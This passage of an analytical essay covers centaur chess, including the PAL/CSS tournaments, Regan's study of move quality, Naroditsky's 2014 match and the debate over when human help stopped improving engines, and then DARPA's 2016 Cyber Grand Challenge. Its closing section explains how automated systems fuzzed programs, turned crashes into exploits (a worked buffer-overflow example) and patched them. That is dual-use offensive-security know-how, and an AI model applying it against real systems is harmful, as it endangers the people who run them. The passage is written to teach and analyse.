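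The queen move may have helped, but one game can't show that it was better than the engines' choice. The preparation probably mattered more, since it produced a dangerous position and a lead on the clock. Dobrov had to win the fourth game, but ZackS reached a position that Fritz rated slightly in its favour, and a draw settled the match.

The method also failed at times. In the quarter-final against the international master Jörg Blauert and his computer, ZackS spent a long time on a complicated position, couldn't reach a clear conclusion and was soon close to losing. In the next game, Cramton and Stephen argued over a promising position, missed the best continuation and lost their advantage. Both men said their main weakness was very complex positions at this time control.

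### Kasparov, Cowen and the value of process

Kasparov drew a general lesson from the result: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He thought it more remarkable that such a team had also beaten a strong human with a machine and a worse process. By process he meant skill at "coaching" computers to look deeply into the right positions. This skill had outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other teams' faster hardware.

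An engine protects an amateur and a grandmaster equally against tactical blunders, which arguably removes much of the grandmaster's usual advantage. The scarce skills are then choosing which lines are worth computing time, noticing when an engine is misjudging a position, and settling disagreements between engines before time runs out. A strong player doesn't automatically have these skills and may trust their own judgement too much. Cramton and Stephen had practised these skills for thousands of games.

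The fifth tournament, in 2007, offers some support. The winner, Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician rated 2163, made the decisions alone. He used a single engine, Rybka, because he thought knowing one engine's faults well was more useful than consulting a second engine. In one game he saw that an apparently drawn position might turn into an ending with only kings and pawns, a type Rybka judged badly. He searched those lines himself and found a win.

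Still, nobody measured process separately from other factors. Kasparov inferred the quality of ZackS's process from its result, but the team also had unusual opening preparation and opponents who did not know whom they were facing. ZackS later reached the final of the fifth tournament but came 54th of 112 in the sixth.

In *Average Is Over* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for jobs in which software does much of the thinking. He argued that people will do well if their skills complement the machine's. He thought that knowing one's own limits and deferring to the machine when it is likely to be right matters more for the person in charge than expertise in the task. Cowen also accepted that a person below some level of skill makes the team worse than the machine alone.

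That last condition makes his argument stronger than the claim that people and machines always do better together, because it allows for harmful overrides and predicts large gains only for people who can avoid them. The argument applies wherever machines keep making errors that a person can learn to recognise with reasonable effort. This was true of chess in 2005, at least for long-term plans and some endings. Later critics discussed how long it would stay true, in chess or anywhere else.

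### Regan's comparison of move quality

While writing the book, Cowen saw measurements by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. Regan wanted to know whether freestyle teams played better moves than computers alone. His updated study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to analyse games from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments and from many computer events.

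Each data point is a set of at least 100 moves, usually one player's moves in one event. For the years 2005 to 2008, Regan compared 850 freestyle data points with 849 from computers. Of the latter, 425 came from international computer competitions and 424 from CEGT, a project that tests engines in long matches, which Regan split into segments of ten games. He used three measures of quality:

- Move matching, the percentage of moves that agreed with Stockfish's first choice
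- Raw error, the average amount by which the moves played were worse than Stockfish's choice, by its own evaluation
- Scaled error, the same average adjusted for how far ahead one side was, because players make larger raw errors in lopsided positions

He left out positions where one side was ahead by more than about three pawns.

Freestyle teams took eight of the top ten places for move matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The groups were equal in size, so freestyle teams would be expected to take about 50 of the top 100 if the groups were equally good. On both error measures, however, the freestyle teams took slightly fewer than half of the top places. Regan traced this to the CEGT matches, which had better error figures than the other computer events.

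A player can match Stockfish's moves more often than another player and still lose more per move on average. Suppose that over 100 moves, player A matches Stockfish 60 times and loses 0.15 of a pawn on each of the other 40, while player B matches it 50 times and loses 0.10 of a pawn on each of the other 50. A loses an average of 0.06 of a pawn per move, and B loses 0.05.

The CEGT engines also had more time. Their matches allowed 120 minutes for the first 40 moves and 60 for the next 20, so each side had 180 minutes for a 60-move game, compared with 75 in a typical freestyle tournament. Differences in hardware could have favored the freestyle teams. The error results therefore don't show that people made the teams worse.

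Across thousands of moves, agreement with a strong engine is reasonable evidence of good play. Regan's Stockfish rarely ran for more than 20 seconds on a move, much less time than the players had, but he argued that this was enough to compare groups. He likened it to a net that lets most particles through but can still be used to compare their density in two bodies of water.

But agreement with Stockfish can't prove that people found better moves than their engines. If a player sees something that Stockfish misses, the move counts as a mismatch and possibly as an error. A team with several engines may also score well without any human insight into the position, by playing the moves its engines agree on, because Stockfish is likely to prefer those moves too.

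Regan had already dealt with one version of this problem. His first study, in 2010, used Rybka 3 to evaluate moves, which could have inflated the scores of the many freestyle teams that had played with earlier versions of Rybka. He reduced this bias by switching to Stockfish, and the freestyle teams still led in move matching, even when he added computer games from the following five years.

A more basic difficulty is that the PAL/CSS data covers every entrant, including engines that played without human help. The study therefore compares freestyle tournaments with computer events, rather than centaurs with engines. The lead in move matching is consistent with a useful human contribution, but it doesn't measure how much humans contributed.

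### How strong is the case for synergy?

The best centaurs of 2005 probably did better than their engines would have done alone, but nobody can say by how much. The two amateurs of ZackS would have had no chance against this field without computers, so the missing comparison is with their engines alone. That would mean Shredder and Fritz playing on the same three PCs, with the same opening preparation and no human to overrule them.

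Dieb Fritz comes closest to that baseline. It ran versions of the same two engines on a faster machine, searching up to five million positions a second. It scored 5 out of 8 in the main tournament, while ZackS scored 6.5. Kosyrev knocked it out in the quarter-finals, then lost to ZackS in the semi-finals. These results favour the team with people in it, but chance often produces a gap of about 1.5 points between equal players over eight games, and the two entries did not meet the same opponents or use the same opening preparation.

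ZackS owed much of its success to preparation, but this is hard to classify as an advantage of human-machine teams because the people behind an engine can also prepare an opening book. Sujay Jagannathan, who entered an engine running on 32 processors in the sixth tournament, attributed its improvement since the fifth to better book preparation and fewer bugs. A fair test of human decisions during play would give the engine the same opening book as the team.

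Having several engines raises a similar problem. ZackS could compare the evaluations of two or more engines, while an engine playing alone had only its own. A simple program that applied a fixed voting rule might gain some of the same benefit. If so, the right comparison is with the best automatic way of combining the engines, which no PAL/CSS tournament included as a baseline. Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated teams suggest that choosing well between players can improve play considerably, but that a neural network can learn to do it.

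Later events produced more results for engines playing alone, though on very unequal hardware:

| Tournament | Engines playing alone | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2005 | One of the eight quarter-finalists | ZackS |
| Second, 2006 | Four of the eight finalists | Zor_Champ, a team using Hydra |
| Third, 2006 | One tied for first in the main tournament; three went out in tie-breaks | The team of Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author |
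| Sixth, 2007 | Five of the ten finalists | Rajlich's team again |

The sixth tournament is the most informative because the reports give a rough idea of how many engines entered. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007), written by a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in the event, reports that about half of the 112 participants let their engines play automatically and that engine-only entries took five of the ten places in the final. By this crude measure, human decisions made no difference to the chance of qualifying.

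The categories were also imprecise. One of the five qualifiers listed as centaurs, the international master Dennis Breder, had time to play as a centaur in only two of his games. The organisers also had technical trouble with the automatic entries, and for the seventh tournament they required everyone to enter moves by hand, according to ChessBase's *Seventh PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 up for grabs*. An operator could still play the engine's first choice every time.

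Jagannathan's 32-processor machine, Mission Control, won the main tournament of the sixth event with 6.5 out of 8. Nickel expected it to have a much harder time in the final, where the other players would know what they were facing and could prepare. His report, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, says it finished sixth. Rajlich and his wife Iweta, both international masters, won the final with an engine that one of them had written.

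## Why centaur chess faded

The PAL/CSS series ended in April 2008 without testing a centaur against its own engine, so the evidence gives only a rough range for when human help stopped improving an engine's play. In 2005 the strongest centaurs probably still gained something from their human members. By the mid-2010s there was little sign of a gain, although very few people were checking.

### A grandmaster with an old engine

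One of the few later tests took place in Hillsborough, California, in July 2014, a month before Nakamura's match. Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson, two friends interested in computer chess, wanted to know whether a grandmaster could make up the difference between a weaker engine and a stronger one. Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster, played four games against Stockfish 5 with help from Rybka 3, a 2008 engine. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) gives Stockfish's rating as 3290 and Rybka's as about 3050.

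The time control was 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. That gives each side 75 minutes for a 60-move game, the same as in the main freestyle tournament of 2005. Stockfish had no opening book, and Naroditsky could try out lines on his own computer during play. He expected the team to be hard to beat.

Stockfish beat Naroditsky and Rybka 3.5–0.5. By the Elo formula, Rybka alone should score about 0.20 points a game against an opponent rated 240 points higher, or 0.8 points in four games. The team scored only 0.5, but if Rybka alone would draw 40% of its games and lose the rest, it would score 0.5 or less nearly half the time. The match therefore can't show whether Naroditsky made Rybka stronger or weaker.

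The result is more informative about the question Mao and Levinson asked. If the team had been exactly as strong as Stockfish, with half its games drawn and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, it would have done this badly less than 4% of the time. Naroditsky almost certainly did not close the 240-point gap.

His notes on the games are more useful than the score, because they record several moments when he followed Rybka or overrode it:

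| Moment | Rybka's preference | Naroditsky's choice | His verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, move 15 | A quiet pawn move | The same | The decisive mistake, which lost a pawn for nothing |
| Game 1, move 28 | A pawn exchange | A pawn advance that closed the queenside | Rybka was right, but the position was already bad |
| Game 2, move 16 | A capture that opened the position, at least for a time | A safer capture | Naroditsky was right |
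| Game 2, move 56 | A pawn advance, briefly | The same | A blunder that threw away a probable draw |
| Game 3, move 15 | An exchange of knights | A knight retreat | Rybka was right, and the exchange would have kept the game about level |
| Game 4, opening | Not the King's Indian Defence | The King's Indian Defence | It led to the only draw |

The overrides in this list are evenly split between good and bad, and he and Rybka both chose two of the worst moves. In the first game he foresaw Stockfish's attack on his king, which Rybka missed entirely, but he still played Rybka's choice on move 15 without questioning it.

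The blunder in the second game shows that a person can also worsen an engine's result without overriding it, by stopping its search too early. Naroditsky was exhausted after defending a blocked position for more than 50 moves. He played the pawn advance as soon as Rybka ranked it first, without waiting for the engine to finish its analysis or thinking about the move himself. With more time, Rybka might have rejected it.

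The fourth game is the best evidence that a grandmaster could still contribute. Naroditsky knew that engines often misjudged positions with a closed centre, so he played for one, against Rybka's advice. Stockfish underestimated a recapture that ruined Black's pawn structure but left White no way through. It kept rating its position as clearly better while both sides shuffled their pieces until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule, which applies after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Naroditsky thought he could have tried to win, but he was so relieved to avoid a 4–0 defeat that he closed the other side of the board at once.

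The engines of 2014 still made strategic mistakes that a strong player could recognise. It is hard to say whether someone with more practice could have used that knowledge better. Naroditsky had four games, while Zackary Stephen of ZackS had played more than 10,000 games with engines before he won in 2005.

### Correspondence chess

Naroditsky's fatigue and haste would matter much less in correspondence chess, where players exchange moves by post or through a server and have days to think. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to consult engines, databases and books, but they must choose the moves themselves. Nearly every serious competitor is therefore a centaur. If patient human analysis can correct a modern engine, the corrections should appear in these games.

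These events are extremely slow. One example is a World Cup in *Chess960*, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting positions, making memorised openings much less useful. According to *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), the tournament began in February 2021 with 74 entries. The final started in August 2022 with seven players, who each played every other player twice. Those 42 games lasted until June 2026, when Iurii Koshmak won.

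The world championship in ordinary correspondence chess has four stages: preliminaries, semi-finals, a candidates' tournament and a final. According to the encyclopaedia article *World Correspondence Chess Championship*, the top three from the previous final qualify for the next one, along with the top two from each candidates' tournament. Finalists have usually come through several qualifying rounds against other people with engines.

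Most games at this level are now drawn. In the 26th final, for example, Rafael Leitão and Daniel Povchanič exchanged queens on move 14 and agreed to a draw after move 24, when each had two rooks, two bishops and five pawns.

The draws don't prove that the people no longer matter. Both players use engines and both make decisions of their own, so if they contribute equally, their contributions cancel out. Correspondence tournaments also have no separate class for engines playing alone. Someone could enter and always play the engine's first choice, and their score would be a useful baseline, but nobody could pick them out from the results table.

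### Did engines stop making errors?

Chess engines are still improving, which they could not do if they never made mistakes. The obvious explanation for the end of centaur chess, that engines left no errors for people to catch, is therefore not literally true.

It may be more accurate to say that engines still make errors but people can't find them. The remaining mistakes may show up only after a much longer search, or only when a stronger engine checks the moves. Overriding the engine is then likely to do more harm than good, because the person has few errors to correct and thousands of good moves to spoil. Naroditsky's experience fits this explanation quite well. Rybka was weak by the standards of 2014, which should have given him plenty to correct, but he had trouble telling its good advice from its bad.

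His success with a blocked position is evidence to the contrary, but it is old. Stockfish 5 did not yet use a neural network, and a person who still relied on what they knew of engines' weaknesses in 2014 might now reject good moves.

This explanation would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could collect positions in which an engine's first choice is wrong according to a far deeper search, mix them with positions in which it is right, and ask strong players which moves they would override. The explanation would fail if players caught many of the errors while rejecting very few good moves. It would gain support if most of their overrides were wrong even with unlimited time.

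### What draws can hide

Another possibility is that people still improve a team's play but draws conceal it. With good play by both sides, chess probably ends in a draw. Once an opponent plays well enough to hold almost any position, a slightly better player cannot turn the advantage into points.

Suppose, for example, that an engine playing alone against a strong opponent wins one game in 100, loses one and draws 98. It scores 0.500 points a game. If a human partner prevents the one loss and changes nothing else, the team scores 0.505, an improvement worth three or four rating points. To distinguish that from luck with reasonable confidence, the engine and the team would each need to play roughly 1,200 games. The final of the Chess960 correspondence cup had 42 games and took almost four years.

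An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, goes further and argues that by 2020 computers were drawing against human-computer teams because the human contribution was zero. With equal engines, the games would be drawn if the person contributed nothing, but also if the person made a useful contribution that the opponent could neutralise. Even a perfect player might draw nearly every game against Stockfish. The draws therefore limit how much a person can add to the score, but they don't show that the person adds nothing to the quality of the moves.

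Researchers can partly prevent draws from hiding differences in strength by starting games from unequal positions and having the centaur and the engine each play both the better and the worse side. A good centaur should then win more often than the engine from the better side, or lose less often from the worse one. If centaurs and engines still did equally well over many such games, it would be much harder to argue that draws were hiding a difference.

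### Events stopped before the question was settled

The third explanation is that the PAL/CSS series ended, which removed a regular, well-funded competition open to both centaurs and engines. Some smaller online events followed in the 2010s, but the basic comparison between the two was still missing.

Even the name "freestyle chess", once used for centaur chess, now refers to a different format. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes it as chess with random starting positions, which Magnus Carlsen has promoted because it makes memorised engine analysis largely useless. FIDE (2026) reports that Carlsen won the first official world championship in this format by beating Fabiano Caruana 2.5–1.5. Both played without engines, so the success of freestyle chess in 2026 does not indicate a revival of centaur chess.

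The loss of the tournaments explains why the historical record is so poor, but not why a person would stop helping an engine. It is also unclear whether the tournaments ended before or after people stopped being useful to engines. Sponsors may have lost interest because engines were doing so well by 2007, when they took half the places in a final. Or sponsors may have left for unrelated reasons while the best centaurs still had an advantage, which nobody later measured.

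These explanations are compatible. Engine errors probably became too hard for most people to find, draws made any remaining human contribution hard to see, and the end of regular tournaments meant that few people were looking for it. Only the first explanation implies that the human contribution disappeared.

### How long did the centaur stage last?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and technology, has given the best-known answer. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a LessWrong post, reproduces a comment in which Branwen said that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade", after which a human partner became a liability. He thought this should have been obvious in advance, because there was no reason for engines to stop improving. He also criticised Kasparov and Cowen for encouraging complacency about jobs.

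Branwen had written about the subject at greater length before. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, his essay on advanced chess put the end of the human contribution somewhere between 2011 and 2020. By late 2015 he had concluded that the best human-machine teams were mostly drawing against the best engines. The essay also named four stages through which a technology may pass:

- Subhuman: the machine is worse than people at the task.
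- Human: it is about as good as many or most people.
- Superhuman: it beats the best person, but a person with the best tools can still beat it.
- Ultrahuman: no person can improve its results, and those who try may make them worse.

The length of the centaur stage depends on its starting date. A ten-year stage beginning with Kasparov's first advanced chess match in 1998 would have ended in 2008, before Branwen's range begins. One beginning in 2006, when AI Impacts thinks engines overtook the best players, would have ended in 2016, near the middle of that range. In the newsletter, the stage runs from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 to 2020, more than twice as long. None of these dates comes from a test of teams playing against their own engines.

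Branwen also thought that the stage would have been shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on chess after Deep Blue, which is plausible. Naroditsky's ratings imply that the best engines gained about 40 points a year between 2008 and 2014. If, for example, people can help an engine until its rating has risen by 400 points, the stage lasts ten years at that pace and five at twice the pace. Branwen thought that continuing the centaur tournaments would have shortened the stage too, but more tournaments would mainly have changed when people noticed that it had ended.

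In the board game Go, Branwen estimated that human-machine teams could have had an advantage over the program alone for "a year at best". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but lost one game after badly misjudging a position. Branwen granted that a champion might have caught such "delusions". A stronger version called Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in 2017, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed Master later that year. Branwen's estimate is a reasonable upper limit, but he inferred it from the program's lead over unaided players. A large lead makes it less likely that a human could usefully override the program, but it doesn't show how a team would have scored.

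The title of the LessWrong post claims that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, which goes further than the comment the post quotes. Two board games can't support a rule that general. One reader objected that chess and Go give players limited options and complete information, unlike most human work. Branwen replied that Kasparov and Cowen had generalised from the same games when they liked the result. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't support his own generalisation.

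### Has chess left its "cyborg period"?

The LessWrong essay *Cyborg Periods* divides progress in any field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI outperforms people and does about as well as the teams. The essay places chess and Go in the AI period, after each went through a cyborg period.

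A reader challenged this in the comments, having found a discussion suggesting that centaurs were still better than engines, but couldn't find clear evidence on either side. Another commenter argued that a centaur can always accept its engine's move, and thought chess would leave the cyborg period only when correspondence chess became so dull that people gave it up.

A respondent told the first reader that the supposed evidence for centaurs was weak because it relied on a 2016 interview and a chart with ratings that looked out of date. Engine ratings also come from events where the programs run on equal hardware, so they are hard to compare with centaurs' results. The respondent accepted that a person playing correspondence chess can simply follow the engine's recommendations, and suggested that this makes the human contribution negligible. The respondent guessed that a million dollars of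 computing power would now improve a team more than a top human player would.

The first reader accepted these points but still asked, reasonably, for clear evidence that people had become negligible in chess. The reply gives sensible reasons to distrust the evidence for centaurs, but its claim about hardware is a guess. The other commenter's test isn't much better, because people may enjoy correspondence chess whether or not they improve their engines' play.

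Another comment offers a more practical test, which is how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, it is best to spend it all on people. In the cyborg period, it is best to spend some on people and some on AI, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, it is best to spend it all on AI, because moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

This test can give a different result from a direct measurement of the human contribution. Suppose a person adds 5 rating points to an engine, while spending the same money on hardware adds 20. The person helps, but anyone who wants the strongest team should buy the hardware. Part of the argument in the comments comes from confusing these two standards. Chess could be in the AI period by the budget test even if a few experts can still improve an engine's moves.

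### From choosing moves to directing machines

The dispute so far has been about what a person adds during the game. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a September review of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue that people can contribute in other ways. When engines were weaker, people supplied strategic judgement and engines checked the tactics. Now that engines are much stronger, the useful human work may be to select the programs, tune them, decide how to combine them and step in when something unusual happens.

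The review doesn't deny that people can do damage, and like the override arithmetic, it implies that they have less and less to gain from overruling a much stronger machine. Branwen's view of choosing moves is nearly the same. But Branwen thinks the person gets in the way, while Ciancarini and Pareschi think the person may still be valuable at a higher level. They call the changing line between useful and useless human involvement a "dynamic complementarity boundary".

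Ciancarini and Pareschi's main evidence is a 2023 study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, which compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Conventional tournaments reward skill at chess, while the other two show which human abilities still matter once engines take over much or all of the play. As Ciancarini and Pareschi summarise the study, traditional chess skill predicted results less well once strong engines were involved in decisions, and the ability to choose, configure and manage engines became more important.

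This fits the success of ZackS and Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author, in the freestyle tournaments, and supports Cowen's view of which skills matter.

However, a skill can explain why one team beats another without making any team better than its engine. Suppose ten teams use the same engine against the same opponents. Five always accept its first choice and score 0.50 points a game, while the other five override it too often and score 0.45. Knowing when to leave the engine alone would predict the results perfectly, even though no team had improved on the engine. To show a positive contribution, the better teams would have to outscore the engine playing alone.

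The review makes this distinction clearly and uses the same standard of synergy as Vaccaro and colleagues. Of the 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 that it mapped, only seven evaluated synergy between people and AI. Its claim that the contribution moves is an interpretation added after the mapping, so the 84 groups don't test that claim.

Counting work done before a game raises another problem. People write engines, choose their training data and test each new version. If all of that counts as part of the team's contribution, people will always appear to contribute, even when an engine plays without them for years. The claim that people contribute is useful only if it is clear which human work is meant and what would happen if a program did that work instead.

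### What would tell the two readings apart

Better evidence about individual moves would not be enough, because both readings accept that people may have stopped improving them. An experiment would need to separate preparation from play. It could use four entrants with the same hardware and the same set of available engines:

| Entrant | Who prepares the engine | Who chooses the moves |
|---|---|---|
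| Default | Nobody: it uses standard settings | The engine |
| Automatic | A program selects and tunes it and prepares openings | The engine |
| Directed | A person does that work | The engine |
| Centaur | The same person does that work | The person, with the engine's advice |

Comparing the centaur with the directed engine shows how much the person adds by choosing moves. Comparing the directed engine with the automatic one shows how much the person adds by preparing the machine, beyond what a program could do. The default engine is needed as a baseline because both kinds of preparation might be useless.

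If Branwen's reading applies to all of a person's involvement, the directed engine should do no better than the automatic one, and the centaur no better than either. If the human contribution has moved to directing the engine, the directed engine should beat the automatic one even if the centaur gains nothing more from human choices during the game. Unequal starting positions would reduce draws, and each pair of entrants would have to play at least hundreds of games.

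The people should be experienced at running engines and have time to practise with the versions used in the test. Otherwise a poor result might only show that they were beginners. The organisers would also have to repeat the experiment as new engines came out. If the directed engine's lead shrank with every release, that would suggest that human help with preparing engines was losing its value, as human help with choosing moves had some years earlier.

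## The Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem's match against human teams

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a hacking contest played entirely by automated systems that people had prepared beforehand. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched it in 2013. In the final, on 4 August 2016, seven of these cyber reasoning systems attacked one another on a stage in Las Vegas while their builders watched. The winner, Mayhem, then played against 14 human teams for three days.

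### Why DARPA barred people

DARPA (2016) argued that people were finding and fixing software flaws far too slowly. It cited an estimate that a flaw lasted ten months on average before somebody found and patched it. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed about half a million secure servers, existed for nearly two and a half years before a fix came out in 2014. DARPA wanted machines that could find and repair such flaws before attackers used them, and check far more software than human experts had time to read.

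Tools for parts of this job already existed, but a person had to run them and do whatever the tools couldn't. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017) explains that the ban on human intervention forced competitors to turn those human skills into algorithms, for defence as well as attack. The team, from a security laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built the system that finished third.

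The ban also made the final a clean test of machines playing alone, so it could not show whether they were better than people. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the programme, claimed only that the final had proved machine-speed defence possible in principle. He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which covered only a short distance.

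### A small operating system and a qualifying round

DARPA made the problem easier by writing a new operating system, DECREE. A program asks its operating system for services, such as opening a file, through system calls. Linux has more than 300 of these, and an analysis tool needs a model of what each one does. DECREE has seven, which let a program receive, send and wait for data, obtain and release memory, get random numbers, and stop. Programs can't open or store files, and with the same input and starting conditions they always behave the same way, so a machine can replay a crash exactly. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

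More than 100 teams registered, and 28 took part in the qualifying round in June 2015. Their systems had 24 hours to analyse 131 unfamiliar programs, which all contained deliberate flaws and came without source code. People could start and restart the systems but could not use anything they learned about the programs. A system only had to crash a program to prove a flaw, but it scored nothing for that program unless its patch stopped at least one of the organisers' attacks.

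Seven teams reached the final, including a two-person team from the University of Idaho. DARPA gave each finalist 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total, so differences in hardware can't explain the result.

### How the final was scored

The final had 96 rounds of at least five minutes each and lasted a little over nine hours. It used 82 challenges, each made up of one or more programs, with about 15 in play at a time. Every system ran its own copy of each challenge. For each challenge in each round, a system scored

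$$100 \times A \times S \times E$$

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who designed the scoring, define the three terms as follows:

- $A$, availability, runs from 0 to 1. It is the lower of two scores, one for whether the program still works and one for how much time and memory it uses.
- $S$, security, is 2 if no opponent attacks the program successfully in that round, and 1 if anybody does.
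- $E$, evaluation, is 1 plus the share of the six opponents that the system itself attacks successfully.

A system that keeps a challenge working and secure while successfully attacking two of its six opponents earns 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.33, or about 267 of a possible 400 points.

Teams lost points by patching even when the patch worked. A new patch took the challenge out of service for one round, in which it scored zero, and opponents could download the patched program and look for remaining flaws. A patch could add up to 5% to running time or memory use without penalty, but the score fell steeply above that.

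DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* explains how to estimate the slowdown. If the original program needs 2 seconds of processor time for a set of test requests and the patched one needs 3, the overhead is 3/2 − 1, or 50%. Suppose that this reduces availability to 0.4. Over ten rounds, a system that makes no attacks of its own would score:

| | Opponents can exploit the original in every round | Nobody can exploit it |
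|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patch with no slowdown | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch that reduces availability to 0.4 | 720 | 720 |

The slow patch blocks every attack, but the team scores 280 points less than if it had left the flaw open. Even with the perfect patch, the team loses 200 points if no attack comes.

### How a cyber reasoning system worked

The first job was to find inputs that made a program fail, mainly by fuzzing. A fuzzer takes an input, changes some of it at random, runs the program and checks whether it crashes. If the altered input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Over millions of runs, this can build up complicated inputs without any description of the program's input format. According to Team Shellphish, every finalist used American Fuzzy Lop, a free fuzzer.

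Fuzzing has trouble with exact checks. If a program continues only after receiving one particular four-byte value, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it.

Symbolic execution handles such checks by treating the input as a set of unknowns, as in algebra. Suppose a program reads two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and runs its flawed code only if $x + y = 1000$ and $x - y = 200$. The tool follows the program, collects both conditions and passes them to an equation solver, which returns $x = 600$ and $y = 400$. The method is weak on programs with many possible routes. Each yes-or-no branch can double the number of routes, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion.

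The finalists therefore combined the two methods. In Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, the fuzzer explored the program, and symbolic execution followed only the routes that the fuzzer had marked as interesting. When symbolic execution found a branch that the fuzzer had not taken, it tried to calculate an input that would take that branch and passed the input back to the fuzzer. Mayhem worked similarly. Its symbolic executor and its fuzzer, Murphy, shared promising test cases through a database (Defense One, 2016).

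Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33%, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) by David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who led ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem. He adds that the split understates symbolic execution's contribution, because it often reached the part of a program where the fuzzer then found the bug.

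To score with an attack in the final, the system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, a small program that attacked an opponent's copy of the software in one of two ways. The first was to crash the copy while setting two processor registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, to values chosen by the referee. A crash alone did not score. The second was to read four bytes from a secret area of memory, which took the place of the flag.

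In *Mechanical Phish*, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) show how their system turned a crash into an attack. Their example is a buffer overflow in a program that sets aside 20 bytes for a name. The fuzzer sends a longer name and the program crashes. Symbolic execution shows that bytes 21 to 24 of the input have become the address of the next instruction. The system then uses a solver to find an input whose first 20 bytes are the attacker's code and whose next four are the address of that code.

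This worked only for the types of crash the builders had anticipated. Mechanical Phish found apparently exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. Its builders blamed software errors for some of the difference. They also noted that a human hacker often uses other functions of a program to prepare its memory before triggering the flaw, which their system could not do.

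For the next step, patching, Mechanical Phish relied on general hardening, which makes whole classes of attack harder without locating the flaw. For example, it scrambled each return address with a random number when a function began and unscrambled it when the function ended. An attacker who overwrote the address would then send the program to a meaningless location. Mayhem also used general hardening, and it added safety checks where it had found bugs. It tested the patched programs on inputs it had generated, to see whether they still worked and how much they had slowed down.

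The last step was to decide whether and when to install the patch. Brumley says Mayhem might keep the original, flawed program if the patch added 5% overhead, unless somebody seemed to be attacking. Mechanical Phish installed a patch for nearly every challenge as soon as it could, though if it had an exploit ready, it usually allowed one round for an attack first. Its builders chose this policy a few hours before the start. They expected opponents to exploit about 70% of the challenges, because the systems in the qualifying round had crashed about that share of the programs.

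### Mayhem wins while idle

Opponents exploited only 20 of the 82 challenges, or 24%. Team Shellphish's figures show how much this hurt a system that patched everything:

| System | Team | Score | Challenges it exploited | Flags it captured | Challenges on which it lost flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
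| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most challenges, captured the most flags and lost flags on the fewest challenges, but came third. Its builders estimate that it lost around 17,000 points in the rounds after it submitted patches, more than the 15,590 points that separated it from Mayhem. They also had to withdraw 17 of their 78 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much.

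Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49 and did nothing for roughly the last third of the contest. The hacking-contest player fuzyll (2016), who analysed DARPA's published game data, attributes the failure to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. Mayhem still won the $2 million first prize.

Mayhem's score held up because an idle system kept earning points. In each round, a system that neither patched its copy of a challenge nor made any attacks still earned 200 of the possible 400 points if nobody attacked that challenge, and 100 if somebody did. In the qualifying round, an unpatched program had earned nothing because of the organisers' own attacks, but DARPA dropped those attacks for the final.

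### Was inactivity a good strategy?

fuzyll calculated what a system would have scored if it had connected and then done nothing at all. He assumed that any attack that worked against somebody in a given round would also have worked against the idle system. The answer was 258,500 points, enough for third place and a prize of $750,000.

By his round-by-round figures, Mayhem was 11,701 points ahead of the imaginary idle system after the first 30 rounds and finished 11,542 ahead, so its entire lead over that system came from its early play. In the last 30 rounds Mayhem scored 80,467 points, more than five of the six systems still running. Only Xandra scored more, with 82,207, but it was much too far behind to catch up.

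Inactivity was therefore better than what most of the systems actually did. It was not the best available strategy, as Team Shellphish found when it recalculated its own result under different policies:

| What Mechanical Phish does | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patches nearly everything, as it did | 254,452 | Third |
| Nothing at all | 255,678 | Third |
| Attacks but never patches | 267,065 | Second |
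| Attacks, then patches the challenges it has attacked | 271,506 | First |

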